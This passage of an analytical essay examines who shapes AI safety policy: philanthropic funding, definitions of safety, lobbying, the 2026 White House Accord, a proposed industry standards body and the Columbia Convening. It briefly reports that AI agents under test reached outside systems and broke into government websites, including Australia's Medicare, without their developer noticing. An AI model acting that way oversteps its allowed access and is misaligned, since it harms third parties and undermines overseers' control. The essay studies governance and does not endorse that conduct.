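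Many of the donors and researchers belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members gave high priority to preventing human extinction. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in *Wired* in 2022 that the movement's money was promoting a race to build powerful AI in the name of safety, while people harmed by existing systems got less attention. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was financing fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics worried that the fellows would steer lawmakers' attention towards distant catastrophes. Fellowships influence policy less directly than lobbying or campaign money, but they affect whom a legislator's staff can ask for advice.

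Industrial selection can happen even when the funder has no product to sell. A donor who sincerely thinks extinction is the most important risk will tend to fund researchers who already agree. Those researchers then publish more and train more students, so the field moves towards the donor's view without anybody changing their mind. Unlike industry funding, philanthropy usually doesn't come from someone who would profit from the finding that AI is dangerous. But the two aren't fully separate, since Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

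With so few donors, one decision can also affect many organisations. The FTX Future Fund promised large grants for AI safety and other causes in 2022, then stopped paying within the year when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Todd wrote in 2024 that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had recently stopped funding several categories, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems could be sentient. Organisations in those categories had few other places to apply.

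Researchers on present harms also depend on foundations. Gebru started her own institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from several, including Ford and MacArthur. More donors with different priorities would help both groups and make it harder for any one donor to set the direction of a field.

### How a definition selects experts

Suppose a ministry wants ten experts on AI safety. If safety means preventing harm from AI systems, it might well invite a doctor who has found invented treatments in automated medical notes. If safety means preventing catastrophes, the same doctor no longer seems relevant, though she knows just as much, and she can be left out without anyone arguing against inviting her.

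Something similar happened in Britain in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers on bias could carry on elsewhere, but they could no longer expect attention from the government's main technical body for AI. This is closer to exclusion than to specialisation, because the government made the decision for everybody.

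In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad definition of AI safety, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They contrast it with two narrower definitions, one that limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems and another that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They argue that the broad definition better explains what existing safety research has in common and is better at reducing harm.

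The first of these arguments is fairly persuasive. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on current models, and its methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. The engineering definition would also leave out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, though many people see that work as central to the field.

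Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe how a narrow definition can exclude research. Two papers might report similar experiments on the same model, but only one might add that the results will help control more powerful systems. Under the catastrophic definition, only that paper clearly counts as safety research. The researchers who make this claim will mostly be those who already accept the definition.

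Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm is weaker. They imagine a field that ranks projects purely by how much harm each would prevent, and compare it with fields that rule some projects out in advance. The first field does better almost by definition, but a real field with a broad name wouldn't necessarily rank projects that well. They also exclude much work on power, legitimacy and justice from their broad definition, on the grounds that it isn't mainly about reducing harm. Someone who thinks the main problem with AI is that a few companies control it might still be left out.

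Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, that technical fixes alone can't make AI safe, because the harm a system does depends on the institutions and people around it. They also objected to any group of experts, and technologists in particular, deciding alone which risks count. An editorial can't show how often this happens, but their argument makes clear that defining safety is partly a choice about values, which technical skill doesn't settle.

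*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews what safety researchers work on. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of academic papers, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of 2,783 candidates. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. Other papers dealt with deliberate attacks, poor monitoring and systems that take dangerous actions while learning. The least common category was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers directly about extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field has long been much broader than its public image.

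The review's search partly guaranteed this result. Papers found through the databases had to include a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and many engineers who study robustness wouldn't call themselves AI safety researchers. The search didn't include "fair" or "bias", so it probably missed much of the work on discrimination. It also ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where many people discuss catastrophic risk. The review shows that a broad body of relevant research exists, but not that governments or donors ignore the people who do it. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, evidently didn't ignore them, since it paid for Kasirzadeh's work on the review.

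### Would a broad definition neglect extinction?

People who think advanced AI could kill everyone have good reason to worry about a broad definition of safety. Extinction is irreversible, and 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that only about 400 people worldwide were working to prevent AI from causing it. A field that covered every harm might spend most of its money on the harms that are easiest to measure, and developers could advertise a more polite chatbot as progress on safety.

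Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still get priority, but only if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it wouldn't deserve priority, which won't reassure anyone who disagrees with them about the size of the risk. They also point out that research on existing systems is much easier to assess. That is a reason to expect reviewers to favour it even when work on future systems matters more.

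Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's more practical answer is that people who doubt AI could cause extinction may resist safety measures if they think safety is only about extinction. A broader field could therefore win more funding and political support. This seems plausible for measures that reduce both catastrophic and other risks, such as incident reporting or access for outside testers. It seems less plausible for a costly measure that only makes sense if the catastrophic risk is large, such as a long pause in development.

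Critics of work on extinction make the same complaint in the other direction, that attention to unlikely future disasters takes money and talent from people suffering harm now. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of it with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence that public concern about one risk need not reduce concern about another. The experiments don't answer the complaint about money, because a grant budget is fixed, at least for a year.

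A funder can avoid much of the dispute by using the broad definition of safety to decide whom to invite and whose evidence to hear, while still reserving money for catastrophic risks. The amount would remain controversial, but both groups would be present to debate it.

### Exclusion or specialisation?

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the culture around catastrophic-risk research through its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other and are all based on ideas from effective altruism. For example, a student might find the field through a forum, get career advice from an allied charity, win a prize that the same donors fund, and then take a job in industry or government.

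This is a convincing description of how a community reproduces itself. Many academic fields also use summer schools, fellowships and prizes, so the description by itself shows specialisation. It would show exclusion if equally good work failed to win grants or prizes because the researchers didn't share the community's assumptions, which is hard to establish by studying the community's own institutions.

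Roytburg and Miller studied how separate safety and ethics researchers are by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified papers that matched only their safety keywords as safety, those that matched only their ethics keywords as ethics, and the rest, just under 10%, as mixed. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

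However, 51% of those authors were mixed, meaning that their papers matched keywords from both lists, so the 83.1% depends a lot on how one counts their collaborations. Roytburg and Miller also highlight that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of this dependence on a few people is a general feature of academic networks, in which a few authors have very many collaborators.

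A better measure of separation is the share of research pairs, with one person from each field, who are linked by a chain of at most five collaborations. That share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when field labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but moderate, and it doesn't show that either field keeps the other out, because people often write with colleagues who share their methods. To test for exclusion, a researcher could send reviewers the same paper with either a safety or an ethics framing and compare their scores, or check which applicants government panels turned down.

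People can also be excluded after they are invited to take part. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that AI researchers sometimes limit experts from other fields to narrow input and leave them out of decisions about the research design. Co-authorship data would count these experts as fully included if their names were on the paper.

The clearest evidence of exclusion comes from identifiable decisions. In 2020, Google managers told Gebru, who then co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She objected, and within days she no longer worked there. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. Reuters reported the same month that managers had told Google scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some of their research. The paper still came out in 2021 and became one of the best-known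 criticisms of language models, but Gebru could no longer raise her concerns from inside a leading developer.

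## How firms and governments settle safety policy between themselves

Funding and definitions affect policy slowly, by changing which experts officials hear from. Companies also talk to officials directly. Most of these conversations are private, so evidence of their influence comes from participants, disclosure forms and whatever the parties choose to announce.

### What policy experts have seen of industry influence

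*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. The interviewer showed everyone a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

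| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Putting academics who already agree with a company on its advisory board |
| Control of information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
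| Status | 7 | Politicians echoing executives they want to be close to |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who share its views |

A company can set the agenda without winning an argument. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An expert at a British think tank said that such discussions turn a political question that many groups have a stake in into a technical one that leaves civil society out. But companies often have real knowledge. The same staffer recalled a hearing at which former officials working for a cryptocurrency exchange mixed useful information with points that suited their employer.

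The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list, which probably prompted some of the answers, and found some interviewees through people they knew. They contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and employees of those developers might have described the same meetings quite differently.

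Wei and colleagues call a policy regulatory capture only if it is against the public interest and results from industry influence. Neither condition is easy to establish. Their interviewees suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would presumably disagree about which outcomes were bad. Most didn't think industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and one of them thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

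*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a newer study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, used news articles published around large international AI events. It found 27 known patterns of corporate capture and compared the methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Readers can check news articles, unlike anonymous interviews, but the articles are better evidence that companies tried to influence a policy than that they succeeded.

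### Lobbying and election money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. In the fourth quarter, lobbying firms earned $37.2 million from this work, 38% more than a year earlier.

Lobbying spending kept rising in 2026. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in the first quarter from 11 technology companies and their trade associations. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, both records, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Its lobbyists discussed export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards with both chambers of Congress, the White House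 and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That was nearly twice the combined spending of Anthropic and OpenAI in the second quarter.

Companies' disclosure forms list the subjects they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each, so Meta's total includes spending on matters unrelated to AI. Industry's share of lobbyists and meetings is a better guide to who gets heard than total spending. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered were with industry.

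Donations came up as an important channel in only four of the 2024 interviews, and one other expert correctly predicted that they would become one. By late September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups connected to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups are super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and others don't have to reveal their donors.

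The donors of this money did not all support the same policy. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed for them. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Campaign Legal Center names both OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors, so the $180 million can't all be counted as spending against regulation.

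Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave several reasons a company might want regulation. Its leaders might sincerely want to protect the public, or they might want to look better than a rival in trouble. A large company might also want the law to require what it already does, so that competitors have to bear the same costs. All of these could be true of Anthropic at once. Whatever the motive, a contest between two sets of AI companies lets voters choose between policies without giving nurses or content moderators any influence over what those policies contain.

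### Why officials turn to the same few companies

Governments would need the largest developers' help even without lobbying, because much of what officials want to know about a new model exists only inside the company that built it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for experts, and find them at dominant companies that have a stake in the outcome. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. This lets officials gather their own evidence, but they still depend on the companies to supply the models.

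Treating AI as a matter of national security narrows the group further, because most academics and campaigners have no security clearance. Officials also want to move quickly, and calling six chief executives is quicker than holding a public consultation. Fear of losing to China adds to the hurry. Austin reports that in autumn 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) Companies were making the same argument to officials in 2024. They may have persuaded the government, or the government may have reached the same view independently.

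Officials can push companies to take more risk than the companies say they want. In September, Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Government access to unreleased models

On 1 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that asked for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation the next day, and Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) observes that a frontier developer was offering a full framework just when Washington was looking for one. The blueprint includes "reverse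 federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Whoever offers the first complete draft has a large advantage, because everyone else must then propose changes to it.

The order said that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and concludes that they amount to a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that has seen this happen to a competitor is unlikely to regard the government's requests as optional.

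In early August the administration met the main developers at the White House, and those present agreed to the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration didn't plan to publish the framework. The public and much of the industry therefore didn't know which models it covered, what thresholds it used, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

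The usual reasons for secrecy apply to test questions and detailed findings about weapons. They apply much less to a list of companies with early access, or to a rule about how capable a model must be before the government tests it. A small developer needs that rule to know whether it is covered. Without published criteria, outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies with equally dangerous models the same way, or treat a company worse because they dislike it.

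The action against Anthropic is also evidence that the largest companies do not control the government. It fits Wei and colleagues' definition of capture poorly, because a leading developer lost access to its own market. It is better evidence of a closed relationship, in which either side can pressure the other and outsiders learn the terms later, if at all.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

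On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord is two pages long, including a page that contains the signatures.

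Its main clause says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

| Layer | What the company should do | What the accord apparently leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure it doesn't break into other systems | How much danger is too much |
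| Internal checking | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | How independent that team is of the people releasing the model |
| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who the auditor is, what it may see and whether it may publish |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the other three layers and make sure problems get fixed | Whether to tell anyone outside |

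The wording about breaking into other systems follows real events. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. OpenAI had not noticed these intrusions until researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found them, as Görgen (2026) describes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. This is a good argument for external auditors, provided they have enough access to find what the company has missed.

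The four layers resemble the way large companies control their finances, with internal checks, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. In finance, though, the law also requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, a regulator inspects their auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord lacks this public oversight. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties.

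In another clause, the companies agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety. This clause may be the most valuable to them because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and developers had been calling that law the main obstacle to cooperating on safety. Austin thinks the clause looks like a soft waiver of the law. But an accord can't change a statute, and the government could still object to an agreement it disliked, such as one to slow down.

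The accord also states that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment. The clause about future laws is vague enough to support both readings.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for breaking it but didn't say what they would be. The next morning, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, revealed that his agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks over possible harms to consumers. Days later, Trump appointed him to a new "Super Intelligence Force" to manage the government's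 relationship with the same companies. The companies thus have a reason to keep the government happy, but not necessarily to keep the accord, because the government could investigate a company or leave it alone whether or not it followed the accord's four layers.

The six companies signed at a lunch attended by about 20 executives and investors. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was there, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. No union, patients' group, university or consumer organisation signed. No foreign government was a party, which Görgen sees as part of a wider exclusion of the Global South. The Chinese developers that release the strongest open-weight models didn't sign either, so even perfect compliance would leave out some of the most capable models that anyone can download.

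### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body of their own that would go further than the accord. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the qualifications of outside auditors, according to Stan (2026). It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, according to JRJ (2026), a Chinese financial news site. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, according to Li (2026), who summarised The Information's report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

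The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. Li attributes the order's failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang, while Stan reports that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different views of who has influence. If two chief executives stopped the order, this is the clearest example in 2026 of companies preventing oversight. If officials disliked it for their own reasons, the executives may have made little difference. In either case, three of the richest AI companies failed to get what they asked for, so "industry" shouldn't be treated as a single party. The White House then told the three to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

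The companies based the plan on FINRA, the body that regulates American brokers, but the resemblance is so far limited:

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Nearly every broker that deals with the public, by law | Undecided, with Meta and many open-source developers expected to be outside the first round of assessments |
| Who approves its rules | The SEC, in most cases after public comment | No government body |
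| What it can do to a member | Fine it, suspend it or expel it from the business | Not yet announced |

A broker can't easily keep trading if FINRA expels it, but a developer could apparently leave the Standards Authority and carry on as before, unless customers, insurers or the government began to insist on membership. If they did, the authority would become much more powerful, and so would whoever controls its definition of a frontier model. Some people in the industry already worry that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. Gomez competes with those labs, but he is right to ask who writes the rules.

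The working group discussed several well-known people for chief executive and chair, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, it considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Not all of them had been formally approached, but the companies had reportedly contacted Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

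These people would bring political experience from both parties and technical knowledge, but some would also bring conflicts of interest. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the White House in January 2025, and he left the government in June 2026. Running the companies' own standards body a few months later would be a clear case of the "revolving door" between industry and government that some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected to grow. Barnes would have a different conflict, because the authority plans to certify auditors and METR would be an obvious applicant.

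Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded a body with similar aims, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations. That worry is reasonable, given the similar aims. At the end of September it wasn't clear whether the accord's regular meetings would replace the authority, and by early December the companies had apparently not announced a launch.

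### The exchange on capability limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

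Any such limit needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of $N$ places in a text, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another has a perplexity of 4, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate. Lower is better, and it has fallen fairly steadily as developers have trained larger models on more text.

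Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for completing tasks, and can make it much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

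Kaplan's objections seem strong. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models at the time beat people at this task. Those models were far worse than people at most kinds of work, so comparing a model's perplexity with a human's is weak evidence of how far AI exceeds human ability in general.

Unlike the access framework, this argument took place in public, and anyone who understands the measure can join in. But two companies still set the agenda by choosing both the question and the first proposed answer. They discussed how to measure ability, which is a technical matter. It is harder to decide who would judge whether safeguards are adequate and how much risk other people should have to accept. An agreement would also test what the government will tolerate, because limiting how capable models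 may become is close to the slowdown that Trump had threatened to punish.

### Which decisions should a few parties make?

The best defence of these arrangements is that voters elected the government and can remove it, but did not elect its critics. This supports decisions officials make under powers Congress gave them, such as export controls. It gives much less support to the Standards Authority, which has no voters, or to a capability limit agreed between companies. It also assumes that voters can find out what the government has done, which is difficult when the rules are secret. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction. A government may reasonably reject what a poll favours, but it can hardly claim the public chose self-regulation when Congress hasn't voted on it.

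It makes sense to let a few people decide whether to delay a dangerous release or shut down an agent that is attacking a hospital, because fifty organisations couldn't decide in time. But the need for speed doesn't justify letting the same few people write the permanent rules. Representatives of the three companies had been meeting about a standards body since July, with a launch planned for as late as early 2027. They had plenty of time to publish a draft and invite comments, as FINRA and the SEC routinely do for much less important rules.

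Secrecy is necessary for test questions, instructions that could help someone make a weapon, and unrepaired software flaws. A small group with clearances has to handle those. It could include independent scientists and members of Congress as well as company staff and officials. The criteria for testing a model, the names of the companies with early access, and the rules on auditors' conflicts of interest don't need to be secret.

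*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends a smaller role for government on different grounds. It argues that special interests could capture a central AI regulator too, including AI companies and the teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose incomes AI threatens. This is a serious concern for supporters of wider participation, since a doctor on a standards committee may know how transcription software fails and also want to protect doctors' jobs. But the same reasoning counts against a body that three developers design to set their own standards, where the conflict of interest is at least as large.

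The case for including others is strongest for incident-reporting rules, because the people who most need a report may be neither the company's customers nor voters in its home country. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August, told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and then left the case off a list of incidents it published with its own reporting protocol. Under the accord, a report would have gone to a committee of OpenAI's board. An Australian official helping to write the rule would probably have asked for a deadline and a named person to call.

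## How the Columbia Convening worked and what it produced

The Columbia Convening was an attempt to include other people in the kind of discussion that companies and governments had been having among themselves. It grew out of a public statement about open models, so its organisers had taken a side in one important dispute before the meeting.

### The 2023 statement and the first meeting

Mozilla and Columbia published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023, just before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The statement accepted that malicious people could abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers could deploy them badly, but said the same was true of proprietary models. It argued that public access and scrutiny made technology safer, and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

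The 1,821 signatories had different reasons for agreeing. Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral worked for companies that released open-weight models, so limits on those models would have hurt their employers. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute were known for criticising large technology companies. France's digital affairs minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also signed. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release and manage open models.

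The first Columbia Convening, on 29 February 2024, took up part of that disagreement. The 44 people named in Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) discussed what "open" should mean for AI. The question is harder for AI than for ordinary software, which anyone with the source code can study and change. A language model depends on the data it learned from, the code that trained it and the resulting weights, and a company can release any of these without the others.

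In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) turned the discussion into a way of describing AI systems. They divide a model into datasets, code and weights, and also include the chips and software it runs on and the product that users see. For each part, they describe how openly the developer has released it and with what documentation, safeguards and licence. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, keeps the training data secret and adds a private content filter to its own chatbot. The weights are open and the data closed, and people who download the model don't get the filter. Describing each part separately is more useful than calling the whole product "open", because someone who has tested the chatbot hasn't tested the model that other people will download.

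Basdevant and colleagues deliberately set no minimum requirements, so the framework does not settle the most contentious question, namely which models count as open. The answer matters when a law gives open models lighter duties, as the EU's AI Act does. One participant, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, had proposed a scale with six levels of access. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wanted a yes-or-no test, as it explains in *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI; first readouts available*. It published its own definition of open-source AI that October.

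The US Commerce Department was collecting comments on open-weight models at the time, and Mozilla (2024) announced that its submission would highlight the meeting's findings. According to Basdevant and colleagues, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Hugging Face and Meta also referred to the convening in their submissions. All four organisations had sent people to the meeting, so this shows that participants used the work, but not that it persuaded anyone new. In July 2024 the department recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. It had received more than 300 comments, so the framework's effect on this recommendation is hard to isolate.

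### Who organised the San Francisco meeting and who came

Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics funded and hosted the second meeting, on 19 November 2024. The French government co-sponsored it as an official event before its AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and France's AI minister gave the closing remarks.

Neither host was wholly independent of the large technology companies. Most of Mozilla's income comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. The Institute of Global Politics (2024) disclosed that Google also contributed to a fund that supported Columbia's programme on online safety. Mozilla had a commercial interest in open AI through its start-up Mozilla.ai. None of this shows that Google or anyone else steered the results.

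The hosts published the participants' names but not how they had chosen them. By the affiliations on Mozilla's list, the 51 people came from these sectors:

| Sector | People |
|---|---|
| Companies, including one law firm | 12 |
| Universities and public research institutes | 12 |
| Non-profit organisations | 11 |
| Mozilla and Columbia | 9 |
| Governments | 3 |
| No organisation listed | 3 |
| Facilitator | 1 |

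Two of the three people without a listed organisation appear in the proceedings under Columbia and Mozilla. Counting them would bring the hosts' total to 11 of the 51 people, or more than a fifth. Fifteen had attended the first meeting, and at least 13 had signed the 2023 statement.

Meta sent two people, and Google DeepMind, Mistral and NVIDIA sent one each. Nobody came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which sold closed models and could have given the other side of the argument about openness. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI until 2023, did attend, but as a Stanford fellow. The group still had some range of views, since it included David Krueger, a computer scientist who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The officials were France's national coordinator for AI, an adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

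Participants complained that safety tools and datasets were often Western-centric, but only two participants were listed with an institution outside North America and Europe, one in Abu Dhabi and one in Taiwan. Where someone works doesn't always reflect what they know. Bonaventure Dossou, for example, was listed at McGill University in Montreal but works on African languages. Still, nobody attended as a nurse, teacher or content moderator, so the "practitioners" were mostly people who build or study AI systems.

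### Six weeks of preparation and one day of discussion

A working group of twelve spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper. Mozilla's list marks 16 people as members, perhaps because it includes the organisers. Three of the 16 worked for Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, so large developers helped frame the discussion as well as taking part in it. Alix Dunn of the consultancy Computer Says Maybe facilitated the day's meeting, as she had the first.

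The day before, François, Bdeir and Péran (2024), in *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety*, announced five tracks:

- what existing lists of harms and definitions of safety leave out
- safety tools for developers who use open models
- the future of content filters
- risks from AI agents that act on the web
- ways for the public to contribute to safety systems.

The same five subjects became the five research directions in the proceedings. The organisers and the working group had therefore set the outline of the agenda before most participants arrived, and the discussion added the detail. This is a sensible way to run a one-day meeting and probably explains why this one produced something usable, but it makes the agenda weak evidence of what 51 experts would have put first if asked.

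It is also hard to tell how far the participants agreed, because Mozilla's account attributes most conclusions to "participants" in general and reports no votes. The proceedings have 20 named authors, including Joseph Spisak of Meta and Will Hawkins of Google DeepMind. Even with company staff among the authors, the proceedings criticise companies, including Meta, for offering AI for military use without showing that it is safe and fit for that purpose.

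The meeting took place in San Francisco on the eve of the first gathering of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was already bringing officials and researchers to the city. Mozilla describes the convening as an official step towards the Paris summit, but does not claim that it had a formal role in the institutes' meeting.

### What the research directions ask for

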